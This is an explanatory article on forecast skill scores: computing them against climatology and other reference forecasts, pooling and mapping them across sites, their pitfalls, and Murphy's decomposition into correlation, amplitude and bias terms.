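# Skill scores against reference forecasts: measuring and mapping where a model beats a baseline

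## What a skill score measures

A skill score compares the errors of a model's forecast with those of a simpler reference forecast, or baseline, for the same places and dates. The baseline is often the long-term average for the time of year. The score is positive if the model had smaller errors than the baseline and negative if it had larger ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use skill scores as headline measures of their forecasts. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, also lists uses in macroeconomics, baseball and medicine. Each weather station or grid cell in a region can have its own score, and a map of these scores shows where the model beats the baseline.

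### Error, accuracy and skill

For a single date, the error is the forecast value minus the observed value. If a model forecasts a maximum of 22 °C and the thermometer reaches 18 °C, the error is +4 °C. Squaring the errors for many dates and taking their average gives the mean squared prediction error (MSPE):

MSPE = (1/N) × Σ (F_i − O_i)²

Here F_i is the forecast for date i, O_i is the observation and N is the number of dates. The dates must not have been used to fit the model, because a model can reproduce its training data closely and still forecast badly.

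Squaring makes an error of 6 °C count nine times as much as an error of 2 °C. *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989), a manual from the Canadian weather service, recommends squared errors where large misses do disproportionate harm. Its chapter *Common Verification Methods* also warns that a forecaster who wants a low squared error has a reason to stay close to the long-term average and rarely forecast extremes.

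MSPE measures accuracy, or how close forecasts come to what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to that of a standard procedure. The distinction matters because some weather is easier to forecast. On a tropical island where the daily maximum stays within a degree or two of 30 °C, forecasting 30 °C every day will give a very small MSPE. A forecaster on the Canadian prairies could have an MSPE ten times as large despite knowing far more about the weather. Stanski and colleagues call it inappropriate to compare temperature forecasts between regions without allowing for how much the temperature varies in each.

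Standard reference forecasts include a pure guess, persistence (no change from the latest conditions) and climatology (the long-term average), none of which requires skill. The reference forecast must cover the same places, dates and lead times (the intervals between issuing a forecast and the date it is for) as the model.

### The formula

Skill scores share a general form. Let A be the measure of accuracy, with f for the forecast, r for the reference forecast and p for a perfect forecast:

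skill score = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

The numerator is the gain over the reference, and the denominator is the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the model has gone half the way from the reference to perfection. A perfect forecast has an MSPE of zero, so with MSPE as the measure the formula becomes

skill score = (MSPE_model − MSPE_ref) / (0 − MSPE_ref) = 1 − MSPE_model / MSPE_ref

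A lower MSPE is better, so when a model beats the reference, the numerator and denominator are both negative and the signs cancel. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, note that the same simplification works for any measure whose best value is zero. It does not work for the ignorance score, a logarithmic measure for probability forecasts, when the variable is continuous, because the best value is then infinite. Wheatcroft points out that the skill score is uninformative in that case.

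### One site by hand

*Common Verification Methods* contains a table of ten daily maximum temperatures and their forecasts. The website *Forecast verification* reuses the table with an assumed climatological mean of 14 °C. The first five days are enough for a calculation by hand.

| Day | Observed (°C) | Model (°C) | Model's squared error | Climatology (°C) | Climatology's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
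| 1 | −1 | 5 | 36 | 14 | 225 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 36 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Mean | | | 13.8 | | 56.4 |

The skill score is 1 − 13.8/56.4, or 0.76. The model's MSPE is about a quarter of the reference's.

Despite the high score, the model was more accurate than climatology on only two of the five days. Climatology did better on days 3 and 4, and day 5 was a tie. Most of the score comes from day 1, when the temperature fell to −1 °C and climatology missed by 15 degrees. Without that day the score drops to 0.42. Over all ten days it is 0.80. A single unusual date can account for most of a score like this, especially when there are few dates.

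### The range of the score

The highest possible score is 1, for forecasts with no error, and a score of 0 means the model and the reference have the same MSPE. There is no lowest score, because a model's errors can grow without limit while the reference's stay the same. The score is occasionally undefined, because the formula divides by the reference's MSPE, which can be zero. This happens, for example, if the reference forecast for a desert station is "no rain" and no rain falls there during the test period.

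The skill score is asymmetric around zero. A model that halves the reference's MSPE scores +0.5, but a model that doubles it scores −1. The two errors differ by a factor of two in both cases, but a reader who sees +0.5 at one site and −1 at another may think the loss is twice as serious as the gain. Swapping the model and the reference turns a score of s into −s/(1 − s), so in the five-day example, climatology scored against the model gets −3.1.

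### The root-mean-square version

Many forecasters quote the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the MSPE, because it is in degrees and not in squared degrees. A skill score can use it too. The World Meteorological Organization's standard for verifying seasonal forecasts, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, gives the conversion:

root-mean-square skill score = 1 − √(1 − skill score)

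The quantity under the root is the ratio of the two MSPEs, so its square root is the ratio of the two root-mean-square errors.

| Model's MSPE as a multiple of the reference's | Skill score | Root-mean-square skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A claim of "25% skill" is therefore ambiguous. If it refers to MSPE, the model's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size, is only 13% lower than the reference's. If it refers to root-mean-square error, the model's MSPE is 44% lower. When skill is close to zero, the score based on root-mean-square error is about half the score based on MSPE. The two scores always have the same sign, and they rank models in the same order at one site with one reference.

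The software package climpred, which climate researchers use to verify predictions, describes its mean-squared-error skill score as a percentage improvement in accuracy. That is correct if "accuracy" means squared error, but most people would not take it that way. River forecasters may instead meet a skill score based on root-mean-square error, which the COMET Program's training page *Forecast Skill* (2008) lists for single-value forecasts.

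Wheatcroft makes a similar point with absolute errors. If a model has a mean absolute error of 3 and the reference has 4, the score is 0.25, and the model's forecasts are on average 25% closer to the outcomes. Mean squared errors of 3 and 4 also give 0.25, but a 25% reduction in mean squared error is much harder to explain in words. Skill scores that use different measures of accuracy are not comparable, even though they share a scale.

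### The same score under other names

Several fields use this score under names of their own, and the name often implies a particular reference forecast.

In weather and climate science, a skill score based on mean squared error is called the mean square skill score (MSSS) or mean squared error skill score (MSESS). It appears in older manuals as "reduction of variance". The reference is usually climatology, but a score with any of these names may use a different one.

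Hydrologists judge models of river flow with a skill score called the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, introduced in 1970. Its reference is the mean of the observations in the test period. Nobody could have issued that forecast, since the mean is unknown until the period is over. It is also the hardest constant forecast to beat, because the mean of a set of numbers is the constant with the smallest squared error. In the five-day example, changing the reference from 14 °C to the observed mean of 10 °C lowers the reference's MSPE from 56.4 to 40.4 and the score of the same forecasts from 0.76 to 0.66.

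In finance, the skill score is called out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, asked whether any forecast of stock returns could beat the historical average, and later work adopted their statistic. *Non-Stationary Dividend-Price Ratios* (2019) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the model's summed squared errors to the summed squared errors of the average of past returns. This reference forecast uses only what an investor would have known at the time, and it changes as new returns come in. *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices* (2026) averages daily returns from January 1996 up to the moment of each prediction. Out-of-sample R² is often negative, unlike the R² taught in a first regression course, which cannot fall below zero on the data used to fit the model.

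### Wheatcroft's objections

The denominator of a skill score is the distance from the reference to a perfect forecast, and Wheatcroft objects that no one can issue a perfect forecast of a chaotic system. Measurements of the atmosphere's starting state always contain some error, and that error grows with time, so even a flawless model will drift away from what happens. The best possible forecast is a probability distribution over outcomes. A single number can at best be the mean of that distribution, which is sometimes a poor guess. Wheatcroft's example is the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone, where the wait between eruptions tends to be short or long and is seldom near the average.

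Wheatcroft would prefer to put the score of a perfect probability forecast in the denominator, but concedes that nobody knows it in practice. Suppose that at one site 60% of the reference's MSPE comes from uncertainty that no model could remove. The highest possible score there is 0.4, so a model that scores 0.3 has achieved three quarters of the possible gain. At a more predictable site, where the highest possible score is 0.9, the same 0.3 would be a third of the possible gain. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or an unpredictable site. This is a good reason not to read 0.3 as "30% of what could be done", but it doesn't affect whether the model beat the reference, since the sign of the score depends only on which of the two MSPEs is smaller.

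A ratio also does not show the size of the gain. An MSPE of 0.3 against 0.4 gives a score of 0.25, and so does 30 against 40. If the units are squared degrees Celsius, the root-mean-square error falls by less than 0.1 °C in the first case, which few people would notice, and by 0.85 °C in the second. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two accuracy measures instead. The difference keeps its units and, unlike the ratio, is not biased in small samples.

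The score also doesn't measure how much a gain is worth. Stock returns are so hard to predict that even a score a meteorologist would dismiss can be valuable. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) reports a score of +0.37% for monthly forecasts of the US equity premium (the return on shares minus the return on a safe asset), while two standard regression methods scored −0.46% and −1.59%. The paper calls a positive monthly score economically meaningful, citing Campbell and Thompson's observation that values around 0.5% can bring substantial gains to an investor who weighs return against risk. By contrast, *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but of little use.

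### When to report the difference as well

The skill score is based on a ratio of errors, so it has no units. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, say that users prefer relative measures because squared error depends on the scale of the data. Changing the five-day example from Celsius to Fahrenheit raises the model's MSPE from 13.8 to 44.7 but leaves the skill score at 0.76. The ratio also allows comparisons between temperature and rainfall, or between a mild coast and a continental interior. On a map of plain MSPE differences, the places with the most variable weather would tend to dominate, regardless of how the model performed elsewhere.

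The score corrects for differences in scale across variables, regions and forecast ranges, but not for differences in predictability, because the highest achievable score varies from place to place. The WMO standard is therefore only partly right that its measures, including this score, permit direct comparison across all three.

The ratio also has a drawback when modellers use it for training as well as for reporting. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that minimising the expected squared error leads a model to forecast the mean outcome. Minimising the Nash-Sutcliffe ratio generally leads it to forecast a weighted mean, which gives more weight to possible outcomes that vary little over the period.

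It is usually sensible to publish the difference, MSPE_ref − MSPE_model, alongside the skill score. The difference is essential for deciding whether an improvement justifies its cost, or when the weather is much more changeable at some sites than at others. It also helps prevent false alarm where the reference's MSPE is close to zero, because a model can score −3 there through errors too small to matter. Squared degrees mean little to most readers, so the two root-mean-square errors may be even more useful. In the five-day example, they are 7.5 °C for climatology and 3.7 °C for the model. The skill score alone is enough if the only question is whether the model beat the reference at a site.

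## Computing skill by location, by date and for a whole region

A table extends the five-day calculation from one site to many. Each row is a site s, each column is a date t, and each cell contains the squared error e(s,t)² of the model's forecast. A second table of the same shape contains the reference forecast's squared errors. Averaging each row over the dates gives a score for each site, which can be plotted on a map. Averaging each column over the sites gives a time series, and averaging the whole table gives one number for the region.

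### Three scores from one table

The example below has three invented sites and four dates. Each cell shows the model's squared error followed by the reference's, in squared degrees Celsius.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | MSPE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.4 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 |
| Site B | 1.0 / 6.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 5.5 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 2 / 4 | 0.5 |
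| Site C | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.04 | −2 |
| Mean of sites | 0.50 / 2.52 | 1.69 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 2.25 | 1.09 / 1.68 | 0.87 / 1.68 | |
| Skill | 0.80 | −5.17 | 0.91 | 0.35 | | 0.48 |

The score for a site uses only the errors in its row:

skill at site s = 1 − Σ_t e_model(s,t)² / Σ_t e_ref(s,t)²

The score for a date uses only the errors in its column. Each site can have a weight w_s, which is usually 1 for a weather station and proportional to area for a grid cell:

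skill on date t = 1 − Σ_s w_s e_model(s,t)² / Σ_s w_s e_ref(s,t)²

The score for the region, or pooled skill, combines the MSPEs of all the sites:

pooled skill = 1 − Σ_s w_s MSPE_model(s) / Σ_s w_s MSPE_ref(s)

All three formulas add first and divide last. The pooled formula gives a station full weight even if half its dates are missing, whereas summing the raw squared errors of the whole table would give that station only half the weight of the others. The two methods agree when every station has the same dates, as here.

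### The calculation step by step

1. Choose one variable, one season and one lead time. For each site and date, line up the observation, the model's forecast and the reference forecast.
2. Put all three on the same grid or at the same stations. Temperature falls with height, so a model cell that lies 200 m above a station will tend to be too cold.
3. If any of the three values is missing for a site and date, delete that cell from both tables of squared errors.
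4. Average the squared errors over the dates at each site, once for the model and once for the reference.
5. Divide the model's MSPE by the reference's and subtract the result from 1.
6. Colour each site on the map by its score, and leave blank any site with too few dates or a reference MSPE of zero.
7. Run the calculation again with the reference forecast in place of the model. Every site should score exactly zero.

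Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, recommend a check like the one in step 7 before any verification, because small differences in method can greatly change the scores.

For the height correction in step 2, the World Meteorological Organization's current manual on forecasting systems (WMO, 2023) prescribes 0.0065 °C per metre when centres verify short-range forecasts at stations. The correction for the 200 m difference is 1.3 °C, which is larger than many improvements modellers hope to detect.

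Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the reference forecast for date 2 at site A is missing. Comparing the reference's MSPE over the other three dates (1.23) with the model's MSPE over all four gives a score of 0.59. Deleting date 2 from both tables raises the score to 0.70, because date 2 was the model's worst day at that site. Missing values are often related to the weather, since a rain gauge can fail in the storm that matters most, so unequal gaps can favour either forecast.

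WMO requires a station to have data for at least 90% of the verification period. For comparisons between models from different centres, it recommends using only stations common to all the centres. Dates need the same care. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes scores for several centres' sub-seasonal forecasts, which look a few weeks ahead. The scores come from hindcasts, which are forecasts made after the event using only data that would have been available beforehand. According to its *Verification methodology*, ECMWF uses the longest set of hindcasts available for each system, and the sets differ in period, start dates and number of runs. Each map can compare a model fairly with its reference, but part of the difference between two centres' maps may come from the years they cover.

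Published root-mean-square errors should be squared before they are averaged. If two equally long periods have errors of 1 °C and 7 °C, the mean of those values is 4 °C, but the root-mean-square error over both periods is 5 °C. WMO's rules for monthly and annual averages likewise call for averaging the mean squared errors.

### The World Meteorological Organization's standard

WMO has a standard procedure for long-range forecasts, which look from 30 days to two years ahead. The November 2007 version of the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* tells centres to compare their forecasts with climatology at every point of a grid with a spacing of 2.5° in latitude and longitude. The variables are air temperature near the surface, precipitation and sea surface temperature. (In this standard, the climatology for each year leaves out that year's own observation.)

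Centres must score each season and lead time separately. They map skill for twelve overlapping three-month seasons if they can, or for four seasons if they cannot. They should cover at least two lead times of no more than four months. If the hindcasts include enough cases, centres also score El Niño and La Niña seasons separately, because the unusually warm or cold tropical Pacific in those seasons affects weather in much of the world.

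The standard also calls for pooled scores for the tropics, between 20°N and 20°S, and for the regions to the north and south of them. Centres multiply each grid point's MSPE by the cosine of its latitude before adding. Every circle of latitude on a 2.5° grid has 144 points, but the circle at 60° is half as long as the equator, so each point there represents half as much area and gets a weight of 0.5. At 80° the weight is 0.17. Without these weights, the area near the poles would have too much influence on the score. ECMWF also uses weighted sums in its error formulas and divides them by the total weight, but the total weight cancels out in a skill score. Stations all have a weight of 1 in the WMO standard, so areas with denser stations have more influence on a region's score.

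According to the 2007 text, the pooled scores "will not necessarily reflect skill for any subregion". For example, a tropical score of 0.3 could come from high skill over the Pacific and none over Africa.

The current version is in the 2023 edition of the manual, which WMO updated in June 2024. WMO's list of publications, *Technical Regulations, Guidance and Other Reference Materials*, gives 2024 as the year of the latest revision. The current text keeps the 2.5° grid, the scores at each point and the pooled scores for three regions, with all scores measured against climatology. Centres must now use the same observational analysis to verify the model and the reference. The pooled temperature and precipitation scores are for a lead time of nominally one month. The formulas are now on the website of the centre that coordinates the scores, so a study that cites the manual should also give the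 date of access to the site.

Hindcasts must cover at least 15 years. Each year contributes one case for a given season and lead time, so a grid point's score may come from just 15 pairs of forecasts and observations.

### Averaging skill scores across sites

In the example, the three sites have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −2. Their mean is −0.33, which suggests that the model is worse than the reference. Their median is 0.5 and the pooled skill is 0.48, which both suggest that it is much better. The mean of a set of ratios is generally not the ratio of their sums, and a little algebra shows how they differ:

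pooled skill = Σ_s w_s MSPE_ref(s) × skill(s) / Σ_s w_s MSPE_ref(s)

Pooled skill is therefore a mean of the site scores, weighted more heavily where the reference has larger errors. Site B has 79% of the weight, site A has 20% and site C has less than 1%. In the simple mean, each site has a third of the weight.

At site C, the model's root-mean-square error is 0.35 °C and the reference's is 0.20 °C. This extra error of 0.15 °C turns the regional mean skill score from positive to negative, which makes the mean hard to defend as a summary of the region. The pooled score measures how much of the region's squared error the model removes, but it doesn't show that the reference is the better forecast for someone who lives at site C. It should therefore appear with the map or the range of site scores.

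The median describes a typical site well because a few very low scores have little effect on it, but for the same reason it can hide failures. It would still be 0.5 if site C scored −200, and in a region of 101 sites the model could fail badly at 50 without making the median negative. Also reporting the quartiles, or the share of sites with positive skill, reveals more of the failures.

Another solution is to transform the scores so that they have a lower limit. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, divide a weather model's mean squared error by that of climatology and convert the ratio:

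transformed score = 1 / (1 + MSPE_model / MSPE_ref)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a tie with the reference scores 0.5, and a very bad forecast approaches 0. The transformation also removes the asymmetry of the ordinary skill score. A forecast with half the reference's MSPE scores 0.67 and one with double scores 0.33, equally far from a tie. The three sites score 0.67, 0.67 and 0.25. Their mean of 0.53 is slightly better than a tie and corresponds to an ordinary skill score of about 0.1.

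The drawback is that good forecasts get similar scores near the top of the range. Colfescu and colleagues compared five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which has about half the atmosphere's mass below it. GenCast, a machine-learning model, scored 0.907 and ECMWF's high-resolution physical model scored 0.878. This difference of only 0.029 implies that GenCast's mean squared error was about 26% lower. The corresponding ordinary skill scores are about 0.90 and 0.86.

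### What an average of Nash-Sutcliffe scores rewards

Hydrologists often average the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, the skill score whose reference is the observed mean, over many rivers. Tyralis and Papacharalampous worked out which forecasts do best on such an average. They say the meteorologist Allan Murphy solved the problem in 1973 for probability scores calculated by adding before dividing, but left it open for averages of separate skill scores.

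For example, suppose a forecaster has to predict the flow of many rivers on two dates. Half the rivers will be dry, with flows of 1 on the first date and 3 on the second, and half will be wet, with flows of 4 and 10. The forecaster cannot tell which are which, so has to issue the same two numbers for every river.

| Forecast for the two dates | MSPE | Score at dry rivers | Score at wet rivers | Average score |
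|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 6.5 (the mean flows) | 7.25 | −6.25 | 0.19 | −3.03 |
| 1.3 and 3.7 | 11.89 | 0.71 | −1.61 | −0.45 |

Forecasting the mean flows gives the lowest possible MSPE, but forecasts close to the dry rivers' flows get a much better average score. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2 at a dry river and 18 at a wet one. The Nash-Sutcliffe formula divides by these totals, so a given squared error lowers the score nine times as much at a dry river. A forecaster who wants a high average score will therefore badly underestimate flows at the wet rivers.

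Tyralis and Papacharalampous also prove that the conflict can disappear as records get longer. If the variability of each record settles to a predictable value, the same forecasts eventually do best on both the averaged Nash-Sutcliffe score and mean squared error. The conflict would remain here if the wet rivers stayed more variable than the dry ones however long the records were, and the forecaster still could not tell them apart.

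Pooled skill avoids this problem when someone is choosing between models. If the observations and reference are fixed, its denominator is the same for every model, so it ranks models by their weighted MSPE. An average of site scores can reverse that ranking.

### The two islands

A pooled score can also show skill that a model doesn't have at any site. Hamill and Juras demonstrated this with an imaginary planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. No forecast there can do better than knowing each island's climate. Daily maximum temperatures are normally distributed on both islands with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is +α on one island and −α on the other.

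For each value of α, they simulated 40,000 days of weather. Their forecasts were random draws from the correct island's climate and had no connection with the day's actual temperature. They used a hundred draws a day to estimate the probability that the temperature would exceed zero, and a single draw to make a yes-or-no forecast. They then pooled both islands' results and calculated three common scores. All three should have been zero, but the scores rose as the islands' climates moved apart, and for very large α the forecasts looked almost perfect.

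One of the three, the Brier skill score, is based on the mean squared error of probability forecasts. When α is 1, the chance of exceeding zero is 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cool one. An inhabitant who always forecasts the local chance has a mean squared error of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13. The usual calculation combines the islands and uses their overall frequency of 50% as the reference forecast, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. This gives the inhabitant a skill score of 0.47, entirely because the local chance differs between the islands.

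The same thing happens with temperature forecasts and squared errors. Let the island means be +a and −a, and let the variance on each island be 1. Someone who always forecasts the local mean misses only the random daily variation:

MSPE_model = 1

The mean for both islands together is 0. A reference that forecasts 0 everywhere misses the daily variation and also the distance from 0 to the local mean:

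MSPE_ref = 1 + a²

The pooled skill is therefore

1 − 1 / (1 + a²) = a² / (1 + a²)

The pooled skill is 0.5 when a is 1, 0.8 when a is 2 and 0.9 when a is 3, although the skill against the local mean is zero on each island. Even random draws from the local climate, which have an MSPE of 2, would have positive pooled skill when a is greater than 1.

The false skill comes from using one average for places or seasons with different climates, not from pooling. If the reference is the local mean on each island, the pooled formula gives 1 − (1 + 1)/(1 + 1), which is zero, as it should be. At a station with a January mean of 0 °C, a July mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C within each month, forecasting each month's mean scores 0.92 against the average of the two months.

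Hamill and Juras found a similar inflation in real precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how well forecasts predict an event after allowing for lucky hits. For more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day, the score was about 0.415 when they calculated it once for the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often such precipitation occurs and averaged the groups' scores.

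Even with a local reference, a pooled score gives more weight to places where the weather varies more. In a further experiment, Hamill and Juras used useless forecasts on one island and forecasts that had a correlation of 0.9 with the weather on the other. As they made temperatures on the well-forecast island more variable, the combined scores moved towards that island's score. Skill scores based on squared errors behave in the same way. Suppose the skill is 0 on one island and 0.8 on the other. If the variance is 1 on both islands, the pooled skill is 0.40. If the standard deviation on the second island is three times as large, the pooled skill is 0.72, although the forecasts are no better relative to either island's climate.

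Hamill and Juras suggest calculating a separate score for each group of places with similar climates and, if a single number is necessary, averaging the scores weighted by the number of cases. They accept that outliers may distort this average, and site C shows how large the distortion can be. With squared errors, the pooled score against a local reference is usually the better single number, as long as readers know that it gives more weight to places with variable weather. Dividing each site's errors by its local standard deviation before pooling would reduce this imbalance.

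### Skill through time

Skill scores for single dates are very unstable, so a daily series of them is an unreliable guide to when a model does well. On date 2 in the example, the reference happened to be nearly right everywhere, with errors of only 0.5 °C, 0.7 °C and 0.1 °C. The model's largest error that day was 2 °C, and its score was −5.17. The mean of the four date scores is −0.78, although the model's total squared error was almost 50% lower than the reference's.

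The problem is worst at a single site. If the reference misses by 0.1 °C and the model by 0.5 °C, the score is −24, even though both forecasts were excellent. A reference whose errors follow a normal distribution around zero comes within a tenth of a standard deviation of the truth on about 8% of dates, and the scores on those dates can outweigh all the others in an average.

Averaging errors over more sites makes a single day's skill score more reliable, but the improvement is slow. If the model and the reference are equally accurate, and their errors are independent and normal at k independent sites, the ratio of their squared errors on one date follows an F distribution with a mean of k/(k − 2) when k is greater than 2. The expected skill score is therefore −2 with three sites, −0.25 with ten and −0.02 with a hundred, although neither forecast is better. With one or two sites the mean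 of the ratio is infinite, so an average of daily scores does not converge, no matter how many days it includes. Neighbouring sites tend to have similar errors, so a thousand grid cells may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent sites.

A rolling window reduces the instability by summing the squared errors over several dates before dividing. The next table uses two-date windows.

| Date | Skill on that date | Skill over the latest two dates | Reference's squared error minus model's, summed over sites | Running total |
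|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 2 | −5.17 | 0.22 | −4.24 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 6.11 | 7.92 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 9.68 |

The window has to be long enough for the reference to make some sizeable errors. For monthly data, a window of whole years prevents the changing seasons from producing an artificial cycle. Overlapping windows share most of their dates, so one unusual month in a five-year window affects sixty scores in a row. When that month leaves the window, the plotted score can jump as if the model had changed.

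The last column of the table avoids division altogether. The economists Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch used a plot of this kind to test whether anything could forecast the equity premium better than its historical average. On each date, they subtracted the model's squared error from the reference's, a difference known as the loss differential, and plotted the running total:

D(T) = Σ_{t≤T} Σ_s w_s [e_ref(s,t)² − e_model(s,t)²]

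Summing over sites extends the method to a region; a single series, such as the equity premium, has only one term. The line rises when the model does better than the reference and falls when it does worse. Its slope matters more than its height, because the height depends on the starting date. To judge any period, a reader can compare the line's height at the start and end of that period. A long climb followed by a plateau means the model had an advantage and lost it, which a single score for the whole period would hide. A single large jump means most of the advantage came from one event.

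In the example, the bad date appears as a fall of 4.24 between two rises of about 6, which is a much fairer picture than a score of −5.17. The plot is in squared units, so the line swings more for a variable climate than for a steady one. Dividing the line by the reference's total squared error, 20.16 here, removes the units. The line then passes through 0.30, 0.09 and 0.39 and ends at 0.48, the pooled skill.

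### Scoring cells and scoring their average

For a region, an analyst also has to choose whether to score the forecast for every cell and pool the errors, or to average the forecasts over the region first and score that average as if it were a single site. The two methods can give very different results.

*An Ensemble Quadratic Echo State Network for Nonlinear Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (McDermott and Wikle, 2017) reports both kinds of error for forecasts of tropical Pacific sea surface temperature six months ahead. An echo state network is a neural network in which most connections are random and fixed, and only the final layer needs fitting. The full model adds earlier values of the inputs, and squared terms in the final layer. The simplest version, M3, has neither and can serve as the reference.

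| What the forecast is for | Full network's mean squared error | M3's mean squared error | Skill against M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2,229 ocean cells | 0.288 | 0.345 | 0.17 |
| Average of the Niño 3.4 region | 0.261 | 0.741 | 0.65 |

Niño 3.4 is the part of the equatorial Pacific that forecasters use to track El Niño. WMO defines it as 5°N to 5°S and 170°W to 120°W. (The preprint gives the longitudes as 120° to 70°W, probably by mistake, since that range extends into South America.)

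Two things separate the scores of 0.17 and 0.65. The Niño 3.4 region has some of the largest temperature swings in the basin, so there was more for a better model to gain. Averaging also changes the error. In any region, with equally weighted cells,

mean squared error of the cells = squared error of the regional average + variance of the errors among the cells

When a forecast is too warm in one cell and too cold in the next, the errors cancel in the regional average but not in the cell scores. A model that gets the overall warming right but its exact pattern wrong will therefore score much better on the regional average than in individual cells. Someone who needs to know whether an El Niño is coming may reasonably prefer the regional score, while a fishery in one part of the ocean needs the score for its own cell.

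Both scores are somewhat biased towards the full network, because McDermott and Wikle chose its settings by minimising the error for the Niño 3.4 average during 1997–1999 and then ran the simpler networks with the same settings. M3 might have done better with settings chosen for it. The results cover only one El Niño and the La Niña that followed, with a forecast for every second month from February 2015 to December 2016. They do not include an error for climatology, so they cannot show whether any of the networks beat it.

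The values 0.17 and 0.65 may also not measure out-of-sample skill. The preprint gives the training period as January 1970 to September 2015, which includes the months that four of the twelve forecasts are for. Three more forecasts are for later months but would have had to be issued before the training data ended. The stated period could be a misprint, so anyone who wants to cite either value as out-of-sample skill should first check the dates in the published paper.

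## How correlation, amplitude and bias make up the score

A site's skill score can be low because the forecasts don't follow the ups and downs of the weather, because they swing too widely, or because they are consistently off, such as two degrees too warm every time. The last two faults are much easier to correct than the first. In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates the effects of all three on the score.

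### Murphy's decomposition

The formula needs five numbers, all calculated from the forecasts f and the observations x at one site over the test dates:

- mean_f and mean_x, the averages of the forecasts and of the observations
- s_f and s_x, their standard deviations, which measure how widely each one swings around its average
- r, the correlation between them, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

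Each error has a constant part, mean_f − mean_x, and a part that varies from date to date. The average squared error is the square of the constant part plus the variance of the varying part:

MSPE_model = (mean_f − mean_x)² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x

The reference forecast is the mean of the observations in the test period, as in the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, so its MSPE is s_x². Dividing by s_x² and subtracting the result from 1 gives

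skill score = 2 r (s_f/s_x) − (s_f/s_x)² − ((mean_f − mean_x)/s_x)²

Adding and subtracting r² puts this in Murphy's form:

skill score = r² − (r − s_f/s_x)² − ((mean_f − mean_x)/s_x)²

The first term, r², is the highest score the forecasts could reach given their correlation with the observed weather. It is low when that correlation is weak.

The second term penalises the wrong amplitude. It is zero only when s_f/s_x equals r, so unless the correlation is perfect, the best forecasts vary less than the observations. Suppose r is 0.6 and the forecasts vary as much as the observations. When the forecast is 5 °C above normal, the observed temperature averages only 3 °C above normal. Warm forecasts are then too warm and cold forecasts too cold, an error called conditional bias.

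The third term penalises a constant bias. A bias of half a standard deviation lowers the score by 0.25, and a bias of one standard deviation lowers it by 1, which would cancel even a perfect correlation.

Squaring r does not reward forecasts that go the wrong way. If r is −0.6, the amplitude is right and there is no bias, the first term is 0.36, the second term subtracts 2.56, and the score is −2.20.

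In the five-day temperature example, r is 0.88, s_f/s_x is 0.92 and the forecasts are on average 2.2 °C too warm. The three terms are 0.78, 0.001 and 0.12, which give the score of 0.66 against the observed mean. Nearly all the avoidable loss comes from the constant bias, so subtracting 2.2 °C from every forecast would raise the score to 0.78.

The formula can also be used with other references. If S_f is the model's score against the observed mean and S_ref is the other reference's score against the same mean, the model's score against that reference is (S_f − S_ref)/(1 − S_ref). The climpred package has a function for Murphy's version of the score and separate functions for the two kinds of bias.

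### The correlation needed to beat climatology

The table shows how correlation and amplitude combine when there is no constant bias.

| Correlation r | Amplitude s_f/s_x | r² | Loss from amplitude | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

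For a forecast with full amplitude, s_f/s_x is 1 and the formula reduces to

skill score = 2r − 1

An unbiased forecast has a positive score, meaning it beats the observed mean, if r is greater than half of s_f/s_x. Here r is the correlation between forecast and observations, and s_f/s_x is the ratio of their standard deviations. A forecast with the observed amplitude therefore needs r above 0.5, and one with half that amplitude needs r above 0.25. A constant bias raises the threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.625 when the forecast has the observed amplitude and the bias is half the observed standard deviation.

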